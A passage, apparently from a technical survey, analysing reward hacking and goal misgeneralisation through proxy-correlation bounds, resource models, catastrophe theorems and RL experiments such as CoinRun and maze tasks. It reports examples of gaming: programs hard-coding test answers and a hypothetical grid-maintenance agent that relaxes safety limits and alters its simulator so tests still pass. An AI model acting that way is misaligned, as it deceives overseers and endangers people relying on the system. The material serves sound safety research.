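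Gui and colleagues examined the highest-scoring answers in 65 combinations of 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In six combinations, all in programming, the top eighth of answers was correct less often than the average answer. One of the six reward models improved accuracy when it chose between two answers, but accuracy was 5.9 percentage points below that peak when it chose among 32. Three others reduced accuracy from the start, with losses of between 7.6 and 17.1 points.

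An average measure was more useful in these tests than the theory might suggest. Gui and colleagues tried to predict, on held-out data, where limiting the number of answers would help. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their measure of quality at the top scored 0.98 and the reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy scored 0.97, a difference within the margin of error. In their simulations, though, selection failed even with a ranking accuracy of 0.83 when the errors were larger for worse candidates.

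*Take Goodhart Seriously* claims that the strong form is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because nobody can write down the true objective, and so nobody can know the error's tail or locate the breaking point in advance. The error can also grow in any of the many respects that the proxy leaves unconstrained. Gui and colleagues did locate breaking points for tasks with checkable answers, and 59 of their 65 combinations showed no failure at the top. But choosing among 32 answers per prompt is weak selection compared with training a model on the proxy, and most of what people want from a general-purpose system has no answer key.

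## When an uncorrelated proxy is harmful and when it is only useless

A correlation of zero predicts that optimising the proxy will bring no benefit, but it does not by itself predict damage. Suppose an agent makes one choice among many options. Its designers start from the reference policy and make each option more frequent in proportion to $e^{\lambda\tilde R}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of optimisation. As $\lambda$ rises from zero, true return starts to change at the rate

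$$\left.\frac{d}{d\lambda}J(\pi_\lambda,R)\right|_{\lambda=0}=r\,\sigma_{\tilde R}\,\sigma_R.$$

At $r=0$ this rate is zero, so gentle optimisation makes almost no difference. Stronger optimisation can still do great good or great harm. In the packing plant, the true gain at $r=0$ could be anywhere from −3 to 3 standard deviations.

### Training on rewards that carry no information

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model a language model whose answers an imperfect checker passes or fails. Let $p$ be the probability of a wrong answer, $\eta$ the speed of learning and $r$ the current correlation between passing and being correct. Their equation for training can then be written as

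$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,r\,\bigl[p(1-p)\bigr]^{3/2}.$$

If the correlation $r$ stays positive, training eliminates wrong answers, and a weaker correlation only slows this down. If $r$ stays negative, wrong answers eventually replace correct ones. At $r=0$, accuracy only drifts at random. Rad and colleagues tested this by using deliberately corrupted rewards to train a model to write Python programs. As predicted, accuracy rose when $r$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

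The equation treats all wrong answers as equally likely to pass. Suppose instead that half of a model's programs are correct, and that faulty tests give each of these a 60% chance of passing. Of the wrong programs, 60% contain hard-coded answers to the tests and always pass, while the other 40% always fail. Correct and wrong programs then have the same 60% pass rate, so the correlation between passing and being correct is zero. But training favours the hard-coded programs, because only they always pass. As they become more common, the pass rate of wrong programs rises above 60%, the correlation turns negative, and accuracy eventually falls to zero.

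A random reward gives a policy nothing to exploit in this way. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of the language model OLMo 2 on the same recorded answers with the same random rewards. One version was saved at the end of general training and the other slightly later, after the developers had switched to more carefully selected data. The earlier version started at 2.5% accuracy on arithmetic problems and gained 0.6 or 2.9 percentage points on average, depending on which version had written the answers. The later one started at 13.5% and gained 4.5 or 13.7 points, and one of its runs reached 80%.

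Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right. Mao and colleagues suggest that some updates happened to strengthen abilities that the later version already had but rarely used. Accuracy also started at 13.5%, so it had far more room to rise than to fall, which may account for part of the average gain.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes similar gains in another model family, Qwen2.5-Math, to memorised answers. Memorisation can't fully explain the OLMo results, because Mao and colleagues generated their problems synthetically. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* also reports that such rewards typically make models worse at predicting text in general, so a reward that looks harmless on one task can harm performance elsewhere.

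### What else the argument for harm needs

To get from a lost correlation to damage, the argument needs further premises:

- the policy stays competent after the shift;
- pursuing the proxy uses up or alters something the true objective depends on;
- the starting situation is already good, so large changes tend to be for the worse;
- nobody corrects the policy in time.

Mistakes must also cost enough to outweigh successes, as the bottle-sorting machine showed.

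Competence matters because a policy that gets stuck can do little. The agent that followed the wrong bot lost much more reward than the agent whose view was upside down. When the environment changes after training, a shift large enough to break the correlation often ruins the policy's skills too. This is much less likely when the policy's own behaviour causes the shift, because the policy then keeps training in the new states.

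*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that broad training makes a system less likely to pursue a badly wrong goal competently. Many examples of goal misgeneralisation involve very simple systems, such as an agent that learned to hoard keys instead of opening chests. Any current language model can explain why that is a mistake. Thorstad also told GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

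This is some evidence that a model trained on most of human knowledge will interpret an instruction sensibly. It is weaker evidence about a faulty training reward, which reinforces any behaviour that scores well, even if the model could explain what is wrong with that behaviour. Thorstad also mainly argues against the claim that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity. But reward hacking only requires a policy to do worse than the reference policy, which takes a much smaller error.

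### Competition for the same resources

A competent policy with the wrong goal may not affect anything people care about. The usual argument that it would do harm is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that money, energy and control help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will try to acquire them. Thorstad objects that finding something useful doesn't mean pursuing it whatever the consequences. Most people would find more money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, because they also value fairness and other people's welfare.

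The objection shows that an agent's other goals can restrain it, but the agent must have those goals. A proxy that leaves out fairness gives an agent no reason to sacrifice proxy reward for fairness. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) show how much damage such an omission can do, and they do not assume that the agent seeks power.

In their model, a state of the world is a list of attributes $s_1,\dots,s_L$, and true utility $U(s)$ rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so only states with $C(s)\le 0$ are possible, where $C$ also rises with every attribute. Each attribute $i$ has a minimum value $b_i$. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. An agent changes the world continuously until the proxy is as high as possible.

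If an omitted attribute is still above its floor, the agent can lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy therefore can't reach its maximum until every omitted attribute is at its floor.

As an invented example, suppose software manages a farm where only crop output $A$ and soil fertility $B$ matter. Each extra unit of crops takes one unit of fertility, and the limit is $A+B\le 4$. Negative values mean below a fixed benchmark. True utility has diminishing returns in both:

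$$U=2-2^{-A}-2^{-B}.$$

The proxy is crop output alone, and the farm starts at $A=1$, $B=3$.

| Crops A | Soil B | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 5 | −1 | −0.03 |
| 6 | −2 | −2.02 |
| 10 | −6 | −62.00 |

Growing more crops raises true utility at first, but each further unit of crops adds less and each lost unit of soil does more harm. Across farms that produce 0, 1 or 2 units of crops and use the rest of the limit for soil, the correlation between crops and true utility is 0.95. Across those that produce 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 units it is exactly zero, and across those that produce 4, 5 or 6 it is −0.98. The correlation changes only because the policy moves the farm into a different range of crop production.

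How much harm this does depends on how low soil fertility can fall. If it can't fall below 1.5, the farm ends with a utility of 1.47, which is higher than it started with. If the minimum is 1, utility ends where it began, and if the minimum is −6, utility ends at −62.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove when a low enough floor on an omitted attribute makes optimisation end at or below any chosen level of true utility. This happens for every incomplete proxy and every attribute it omits if and only if, for each level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. The loss may be limited for any fixed set of floors, but no single limit holds for all floors.

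They also give a sufficient condition that is easier to check. Utility and resource use must each be a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and each unit increase in an attribute must use at least some fixed minimum amount of resources. As an attribute rises, the utility gained per unit of resources must never increase and must tend to zero. The farm meets all of these requirements. If instead each unit of crops were always worth 2 and each unit of soil always worth 1, swapping soil for crops would raise true utility for ever, and the incomplete proxy would do no harm.

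Diminishing returns are plausible for most things people value, but it is less plausible that total resources never grow, the proxy never changes and the agent optimises it to the end. The result is best read as describing where a fixed, incomplete proxy leads if nothing interrupts the optimisation.

The model also covers only proxies that ignore some attributes entirely. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report Neth's objection that proxies which use every attribute in a simplified way deserve equal attention, and prove that these proxies can fail too. A state is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. If the possible states are bounded, some proxy that rises with every attribute leads to a utility of $\eta$ or less exactly when some efficient state has a utility of $\eta$ or less.

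On the farm, every point with $A+B=4$ is efficient, including the one where the soil is ruined. A proxy of $A+0.01B$ counts both crops and soil but still rewards trading soil for crops until soil reaches its minimum. Including every attribute that matters in the proxy therefore doesn't protect the designers if the weights are badly wrong, although it prevents the agent from wasting resources.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that one remedy is to forbid the agent to change the omitted attributes. If these stay fixed, designers can choose a proxy that equals true utility in every state the agent is allowed to reach, so any gain in the proxy is also a gain in true utility. On the farm, holding soil at 3 would prevent the damage, but it would also keep crops from rising above 1. The remedy is useful mainly where some resources are idle, and it requires the agent to avoid affecting things that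 nobody has listed.

### Why an arbitrary goal can be worse than random behaviour

Optimising a proxy unrelated to what people want is more likely to do damage when the reference policy already does well and most other reachable outcomes are worse, because large gains are then much rarer than large losses. The OLMo models were in the opposite position, since their accuracy was so low that almost any change in it had to be an improvement.

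Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that the world is a good starting point in this sense. They compare an agent that knows nothing about its environment or people's preferences with one that understands its environment perfectly but maximises a reward unrelated to those preferences. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that maximises the output of another untrained network would rearrange the world to produce whatever images that network happened to score highest.

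Competence can make an uncorrelated proxy harmful instead of only useless. Suppose a robot has 1,000 possible plans, 990 of which leave it harmlessly on the floor. The other ten each lead to a different outcome, and nine of those outcomes are harmful. A plan picked at random does harm 0.9% of the time. If each of the 11 outcomes is instead given a random reward and the robot reaches the one with the highest reward, every outcome is equally likely to be that one, so the robot does harm with probability 9/11, or 82%. The random reward has no systematic relation to the true reward, so the harm comes from the robot's ability to reach outcomes that random behaviour almost never produces.

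Marklund and colleagues call the best expected value without information the *contemporary value*, $V_0$, and the best expected value from maximising an unrelated reward the *primordial value*, $\bar V$. They assume $V_0$ is much higher than $\bar V$ and give examples of why it might be, but do not derive it. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two.

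Their main theorem gives the least information a proxy must contain to avoid this. Let $I(R;\tilde R)$ be the number of bits that the proxy carries about the true reward, let $\bar\sigma$ be the standard deviation of true reward when the agent maximises the best unrelated reward, and let $p_{\max}$ be the highest probability with which a capable agent can bring about any particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. If expected true reward is at least $V^\dagger$, then

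$$I(R;\tilde R)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p_{\max}}\,D\!\left(V^\dagger\,\Vert\,\bar V+\tfrac12\bar\sigma\right),\qquad D(x\Vert y)=x\log_2\frac xy+(1-x)\log_2\frac{1-x}{1-y}.$$

The factor $D$ reflects how hard it is to identify one acceptable outcome. The factor $1/p_{\max}$ appears because designers don't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so they have to identify many acceptable ones to ensure that the agent can probably reach at least one.

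The theorem requires the true rewards of different outcomes to be independent of one another and of which outcomes the agent can bring about. The agent must also know its environment and maximise a fixed proxy that depends only on outcomes, so the theorem does not cover a system trained to imitate people's actions.

The amount of information required varies widely with the inputs. With a threshold of 0.5, $\bar V+\tfrac12\bar\sigma=0.01$ and $p_{\max}$ of one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues have far larger numbers in mind, and suggest that describing a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes. But the number of bits needed to identify an acceptable outcome depends on how rare such outcomes are, not on how long their descriptions are. If one outcome in a thousand were acceptable, about ten bits would be enough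 to identify one.

Real preferences also carry over from one outcome to another, as when someone who objects to a blackout on Monday also objects to one on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version in which outcomes fall into groups with the same true reward, though different groups remain independent. The relevant probability is then the probability of reaching a group. If an agent could reliably reach even one group, such as all the futures in which it stays switched off, $1/p_{\max}$ would be close to 1 and the bound would shrink to a few bits in this example. Marklund and colleagues argue that $p_{\max}$ may remain tiny for a coding agent even with groups, but their argument depends on a further assumption about which outcomes are attainable together.

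These objections weaken the claim that a safe reward needs an impractical amount of information, but the robot example doesn't depend on that claim. It requires only a capable agent, an unrelated goal and a world in which most outcomes the agent can reach are bad.

Limiting capability helps because it keeps the agent close to behaviour that was already safe. In the example of the robot with 1,000 plans, suppose the designers reweight the plans' probabilities in proportion to $e^{\lambda\tilde R}$, with proxy rewards between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=1$, no plan can become more than 2.7 times as likely as before, so the probability of harm is at most 2.4%, whichever outcomes the proxy favours.

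Marklund and colleagues prove that a limited agent can also be useful. For any positive amount of information about true reward, some proxy contains no more than that amount and raises expected value above $V_0$ when optimised at a suitable strength. The only other condition is that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value. The theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but most proxies may still be unsuitable. A random proxy has no systematic correlation with true reward, so there is no reason to expect even gentle optimisation of it to help.

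### Correction in time

Marklund and colleagues accept that most known cases of reward hacking were benign and that designers can usually fix a particular fault once they find it. If people always noticed a failing policy and switched it off, a lost correlation would waste little more than the time it took them to notice.

Optimisation can also affect the signs people rely on. Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent relaxes the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Both measures improve while the risk of a serious blackout grows. Designers could forbid these two tricks, but they can't list every possible trick in advance.

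In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy, people inspect the world at regular intervals and can then replace the proxy or switch the agent off. This guarantees nothing unless the agent's behaviour is restricted, because the agent could destroy a large amount of an attribute the proxy omits, for a tiny gain in the proxy, before the first inspection. Without such a restriction, the best guarantee would come from switching the agent off at once.

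They therefore assume that the agent doesn't waste resources, so it lowers an omitted attribute only to raise an included one. They also choose the proxy attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, the utility added per unit of resources. Any small enough change that raises the proxy then also raises true utility, and people can update which attributes the proxy includes as sensitivities change.

At the start of the farm example, the sensitivity is 0.35 for crops and 0.09 for soil, so crops are the right proxy at first. If people check after every half unit of extra crops and stop when the sensitivities are equal, the farm ends at its best state, with 2 units of crops and 2 of soil. If they check only after every 3 units, crops have reached 4 by the first inspection and utility has dropped from 1.38 to 0.94. How often people need to check therefore depends on how fast the agent changes the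 world.

Combining the two remedies can work even better in larger problems. At each inspection, people let the agent trade only the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one, with everything else held fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under suitable smoothness and curvature assumptions, this leads to the best possible state. Like any form of correction, it fails if the agent can prevent people from changing its proxy. People must also notice a loss while they can still reverse it, and they might not be able to restore exhausted soil.

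### Reward errors that are harmless or helpful

The models so far mostly concern agents that maximise a proxy completely, but real training proceeds gradually and may end long before that point. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse how reward errors affect policy gradient, the standard family of methods for training language models by reinforcement learning. Each possible answer $y$ has a score, and a higher score makes the answer more likely. In the simplest version of their model, the score changes at the rate

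$$\pi(y)\,\bigl[\tilde R(y)-J(\pi,\tilde R)\bigr].$$

An answer therefore gains ground only if its proxy reward is above the current average, and it gains faster if it is already common.

An answer with a below-average reward becomes less likely whether its reward is slightly or far too low, so even a large error is mostly harmless unless the answer is among the best. When answers share features, this also requires that good answers don't make the bad one more likely through their similarity to it.

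Errors on very rare answers are also harmless, at least for a time, because the rate is proportional to how common the answer is. This is consistent with the earlier results on rare, extreme errors. Those results are about which answer scores highest among a huge number, or which policies exist, whereas Shang and colleagues follow training for a limited time with rewards between −1 and 1. Their guarantee weakens quickly as training continues. With answer features of length 1 and errors of up to 2, it keeps the policy within 1% of the one trained on true reward for training time $T$ only if the affected answers have an initial probability of at most $0.01\,e^{-10T}$. That is about 5 in 10 million at $T=1$ and 2 in 100 billion at $T=2$.

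Some errors in the proxy help training. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and that the mediocre answer is much more common than the best one at first. Training on the true reward first makes the mediocre answer dominate, and then progress almost stops. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, probability moves directly to the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can shorten training by an arbitrarily large amount if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

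A similar effect occurred when a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, was trained to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier for the model than the other, giving half the reward for following either one could lead it to learn only the easy instruction. Rewarding only answers that followed both allowed it to learn both. When the two were about equally difficult, both reward schemes tended to work well.

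The proofs cover a single prompt, a simplified policy and exact gradients. The helpful errors mainly speed up training, since in the simplest version the true reward would eventually lead to the same best answer. Developers also cannot yet reliably identify harmless errors in advance. Shang and colleagues adjusted the usual accuracy score for reward models to ignore errors that their theory treats as harmless. The new score was usually better than the old one at predicting which of 13 reward models would improve a language model most, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

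### Which conditions lead to harm

Harm depends on the true value of what the optimised policy does, which an average over ordinary behaviour may barely reflect.

A proxy can therefore lose its correlation with the true reward without becoming harmful. In the example with the mediocre answer, suppose the initial policy gives the best answer 1% of the time, the mediocre one 49% and bad ones 50%. The correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.12, and it drops to 0.01 if the initial policy gives the best answer only once in 10,000 times. Yet maximising the proxy always leads to the best answer, so the value gap is zero.

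Optimising a proxy can also be harmful without a breakdown in correlation. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction where an agent controls two switches. Letting both trains go straight has a true value of 0.9, turning only one has a value of 0.7 or 0.4 depending on the train, and turning both causes a crash worth 0. The proxy is correct for the first three settings but gives the crash a value of 1. If ordinary operation causes a crash once in 1,000 cases and divides the rest equally among the other settings, the correlation between the proxy and the true value is 0.99. An agent that maximises the proxy still chooses the crash every time. In simulated control tasks, proxies that correlate positively with the true objective under ordinary behaviour have also led to harm.

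Cross and colleagues prove that harmful proxies exist however strict the test of accuracy is. In a continuous world, a proxy can be almost exactly right in all but a tiny share of states and still be highest in the worst state. But they call their construction unnatural, and they don't estimate how often training would produce anything like it. Harm is harder to guarantee when many states are perfect. If 30 of 100 states are perfect, a proxy must be wrong about at least 31 states before maximising it is certain to lead to the worst one.

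More ordinary errors can have the same effect. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) constructs an environment where slightly rewarding a useful step for its own sake leads to severe misalignment. For instance, if opening a chest earns 1 point and picking up a key earns 0.01, an agent that can collect 200 keys in the time it takes to open one chest will earn more by ignoring chests.

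Each of the following sets of conditions is proved sufficient for harm within the model concerned:

- Wrong answers remain more likely than correct ones to pass a checker, and all wrong answers are equally likely to pass. Accuracy then falls to zero.
- An agent fully optimises a fixed proxy that omits something valuable, which competes for limited resources with what the proxy includes. Returns diminish as described above, and the omitted attribute can fall far enough.
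- A fully capable agent maximises a fixed proxy with less information than the bound of Marklund and colleagues requires, and true rewards are independent across outcomes and of what the agent can achieve.

Other conditions only raise the risk:

- The policy remains competent in the new situations.
- The starting point is good, and most other outcomes within reach are worse.
- The proxy depends on the same resources as the true objective, even if the remaining conditions of the resource model do not hold.
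- Training continues long enough for errors on initially rare behaviour to matter.
- People notice the damage slowly or can't reverse it.

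## Experiments in which the environment changes after training

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues used it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an early demonstration of goal misgeneralisation. Their agents saw only the pixels on the screen, and their only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. A program generated a wide variety of levels, so the agents couldn't succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves. But in every training level, the coin was against the wall at the far right.

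After training, the researchers moved the coin to random places within reach. The agents still handled enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level. Ten training runs with different random seeds gave consistent results. In training, an agent that reached the end always got the coin too, so no agent had ever lost reward by ignoring it.

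An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed a visible coin less often than this baseline, so the coin had some influence on them. When the researchers placed the coin at a random position in just 2% of training levels, agents missed it far less often, and raising that percentage reduced misses further.

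Moving the coin could not show whether the agents had learned to move right or to head for a wall, because both lead to the same place. Further tests supported "move right". In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had generalised by colour rather than shape.

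Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to reach a particular coloured shape in a maze, then trained most of them to reach a different one. They then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects and fitted a single score per object to some of the pairs. For 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often, so the agents' preferences in new situations were largely consistent.

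Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the result with the gem. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even for features that the second stage did not reward. When two features predict reward equally well in training, the one the agent pursues later therefore depends on the network and its training history.

### Distinguishing levels in training and deployment

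Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) analyse this kind of failure mathematically in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a distinguishing level *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a true return more than $C$ below the best possible on that level. On all other levels, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. As before, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the shares of distinguishing levels in training and deployment. All returns lie between 0 and 1.

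Training rarely finds a perfect policy, so suppose it finds one whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. By the theorem, if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, some policy meets this standard in training but, after deployment, pursues the proxy goal perfectly and loses more than $\beta C$ of true return.

To prove it, construct a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal on every level and loses more than $C$ on each distinguishing one. It loses nothing on the other levels, by definition. If $\ell_{\text{train}}$ and $\ell_{\text{deploy}}$ are its average losses on the distinguishing levels in training and deployment, then

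$$\text{training loss}=\alpha\,\ell_{\text{train}}\le\alpha\le\varepsilon,\qquad \text{deployment loss}=\beta\,\ell_{\text{deploy}}>\beta C.$$

Suppose $\alpha=0.01$, $\beta=1$ and $C=1$. (Strictly, $C$ must be slightly below 1, because no policy can lose more than 1 when returns lie between 0 and 1.) A policy that earns 1 on 99 of every 100 training levels and 0 on the other has an average training return within 0.01 of perfect, but it earns 0 after deployment.

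For a fixed policy, the loss is linear in $\beta$ if the mix of distinguishing levels stays the same. The policy in the example loses 0.1 at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.5 at $\beta=0.5$. In a simple version of CoinRun, the loss is also linear in the correlation. Suppose a reference agent reaches the end of half the levels. On ordinary levels it gets the coin exactly when it reaches the end. On distinguishing levels it gets the coin half the time, whether or not it reaches the end. The correlation between reaching the end and getting the coin is then $r=1-\beta$. A policy that always reaches the end, but never touches a coin elsewhere, loses $1-r$ points per level.

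The sharp change comes from the policy that training produces as $\alpha$ falls, because training does less to make the policy follow the true goal when distinguishing levels are rarer. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, a policy can fail completely on distinguishing levels if they make up 1% of training, but it can lose at most $0.01/0.05=0.2$ on them if they make up 5%, and at most 0.1 if they make up 10%.

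These figures are limits on what could happen. The theorem shows that a bad policy can appear nearly optimal, but not that training will produce one.

### When training found the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents to control a mouse in mazes of 13 by 13 cells. They varied $\alpha$, the share of distinguishing levels in training, from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison, and tested the agents on levels that were nearly all distinguishing. The last column of the table below gives the approximate $\alpha$ at which standard training became reliable.

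| Task | Ordinary training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

In the first two tasks, the mouse earned a reward only for reaching the cheese. In the third, it earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Below the thresholds, the agents still did well on ordinary levels. On distinguishing levels, depending on the task, they went to the corner or the dish, or collected more keys than they could use, so they had kept their skill but learned the wrong goal.

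Agents could learn the proxy even when training included many counterexamples. The agents in Cheese in the Corner trained for 200 million steps, with 256 levels for every 32,768 steps, or about 1.6 million levels in total. At $\alpha=0.01$, the cheese was in a random place in about 16,000 of these levels, and the agents still learned to go to the corner.

Longer training helped only slightly. In Cheese on a Dish, agents trained with 0.1% distinguishing levels gradually stopped following the dish after 200 million steps. With a smaller share of these levels, even 1.5 billion steps did not stop agents from following it.

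How easily the agent could detect the proxy also mattered. In the main version of this task, the agent's input contained six copies of the dish's position but only one of the cheese's. With one copy of each, standard training was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were very rare. The thresholds of 1% and 10% therefore don't apply generally. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports a quite different threshold for a language model, which learned to follow a misleading cue when the cue was right in 80% of training examples but largely did not when the cue was right in 70%.

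### Training on the levels with the most regret

If distinguishing levels are too rare to affect training, designers can make them more common. They may not know which levels these are, but they can look for levels where the policy's regret, or value gap, is high. *Minimax regret training* uses a second program, the adversary, to choose levels where the policy's regret is high, while the policy learns to reduce it:

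$$\min_\pi\ \max_\Lambda\ G(\pi;\Lambda).$$

Here $\Lambda$ is a distribution over levels and $G$ is the policy's average regret on that distribution. If the mouse always goes to the corner, the adversary chooses levels with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to look for the cheese.

Suppose training finds a policy whose highest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, if the agent can see which level it is in, this policy is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best true return for any deployment distribution over the same set of levels, whatever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are. This is because some policy is then optimal on every level, so the lowest achievable value of the highest regret is 0 and the trained policy's regret is at most $\varepsilon$. If the agent can't fully observe the level, no policy may be optimal everywhere, and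 the bound grows from $\varepsilon$ to at most $\varepsilon$ plus the lowest achievable value of the highest regret.

The adversary has to look for levels with high regret, not just low return. If walls completely block the way to the cheese, every policy earns 0, so the level has no regret and the mouse learns nothing from it. When the adversary looked for low return instead, about 80% of the levels it stored were unsolvable in most settings of Cheese in the Corner. The resulting agents did badly even on ordinary levels.

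The researchers tested two practical methods. *Prioritised level replay* stores levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. *ACCEL* also makes small random changes to the stored levels. Both took about twice as long to run as standard training. In Cheese in the Corner, every version of these methods worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while standard training failed. When ACCEL could calculate regret exactly, it was robust in all three tasks even with one distinguishing level in 100,000.

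Exact regret is rarely available because computing it requires knowing the best possible return. A common substitute for that return is the highest return the agent has earned on the level. If the best possible return is 3 but the agent has never earned more than 1, a policy that earns 1 appears to have no regret when its true regret is 2. This was a particular problem in Keys and Chests, where an agent was unlikely to find a good route by chance on the levels with few chests. ACCEL with this estimate did worse there than standard training.

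Both methods also failed when the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels ($\alpha=0$), because the random changes in the main experiments could not create any. When the changes could move the cheese or swap the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL worked even at $\alpha=0$. The guarantee therefore depends on designers including the right kind of variation in the set of possible levels, even if they don't know which levels will matter.

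It also depends on the reward being correct on those levels. At the motorway junction, a policy that stops cars on the ramp has low regret when regret is measured by average speed, so an adversary using that proxy would have no incentive to select traffic in which stopping does harm.

### Spurious correlations in driving and robotics

Mazes with one obvious proxy make the cause of failure easy to see, but they are very different from real control problems. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, built eight more realistic tasks, four with simulated cars and four with simulated robot arms. In each task, two features of the situation are correlated during training because of something the agent doesn't observe, and the test breaks that correlation. In one driving task, for example, the number of vehicles during training depends on whether it is day or night.

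The experiments compared soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with RSC-SAC, the method the paper proposes. Scores in the table are scaled so that 1 is what soft actor-critic earned in the conditions it was trained in.

| Task | Standard, shifted | RSC-SAC, training conditions | RSC-SAC, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving: Brightness | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Driving: Behavior | 0.13 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
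| Driving: Crossing | 0.81 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Driving: CarType | 0.63 | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| Robot arm: Lift | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Robot arm: Stack | 0.26 | 1.04 | 0.77 |
| Robot arm: Wipe | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Robot arm: Door | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

The standard algorithm kept 40% of its reward on average, but the share ranged from 8% to 81% across tasks. The loss therefore depends heavily on the task as well as on the broken correlation.

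Training with small random disturbances, a common way to make policies robust, did not solve the problem. On the Crossing task, two versions of this approach scored 0.47 and 0.60 after the shift, below the standard algorithm's 0.81. Heavy traffic at night is a large and specific change, so a policy that copes with slightly noisy observations can still fail in it.

RSC-SAC creates examples that break the correlations. It replaces one feature of a recorded situation, such as brightness, with the value from another situation that differs greatly in this feature but little in the others. A learned model then predicts what would happen next, and the policy trains on a mixture of real and altered data. Replacing a feature can also break a genuine causal link, so altering more data isn't always better. The method worked well when it altered between 20% and 70% of the data. At 1% it added no robustness,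 and above 80% performance fell sharply even in the training conditions.

The results are good evidence that a broken correlation can ruin a policy's performance on a realistic task. They are weaker evidence about goals, because the scores do not show whether the policy competently pursued something else or stopped acting competently. The correlation here is also between two features of the situation, while the correlation $r$ in the earlier bounds is between two rewards.

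### Correlations created by the policy's own habits

Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) show in *Bad Habits* that a policy can itself create a misleading correlation, an effect they call *policy confounding*. Checking the training environment for such correlations is therefore not enough to avoid these failures.

In one experiment, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze, then has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. It gains 1 point for reaching the correct goal, loses 1 for reaching the wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each step. The agent can remember the signal, but a trained agent doesn't need to. It learns to go up immediately after a green signal and down after a purple one, so its position shows which goal is correct.

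An agent's position is uncorrelated with the signal when it moves at random, but perfectly correlated once it has settled on the two shortest routes. The researchers then put ice in the middle of the maze, which pushed agents from the upper route to the lower one or vice versa. Just after being pushed, an agent's position indicated the wrong goal, so an agent that relied on position alone would lose a point where it used to earn one.

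Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a widely used algorithm that learns only from how the current policy behaves. Performance in the icy maze rose at first, then fell as the agents settled on their preferred routes. Performance in the original maze stayed high, so a test there would not have revealed the problem. The researchers changed the environment, but the agents' own policy had created the correlation that this change broke.

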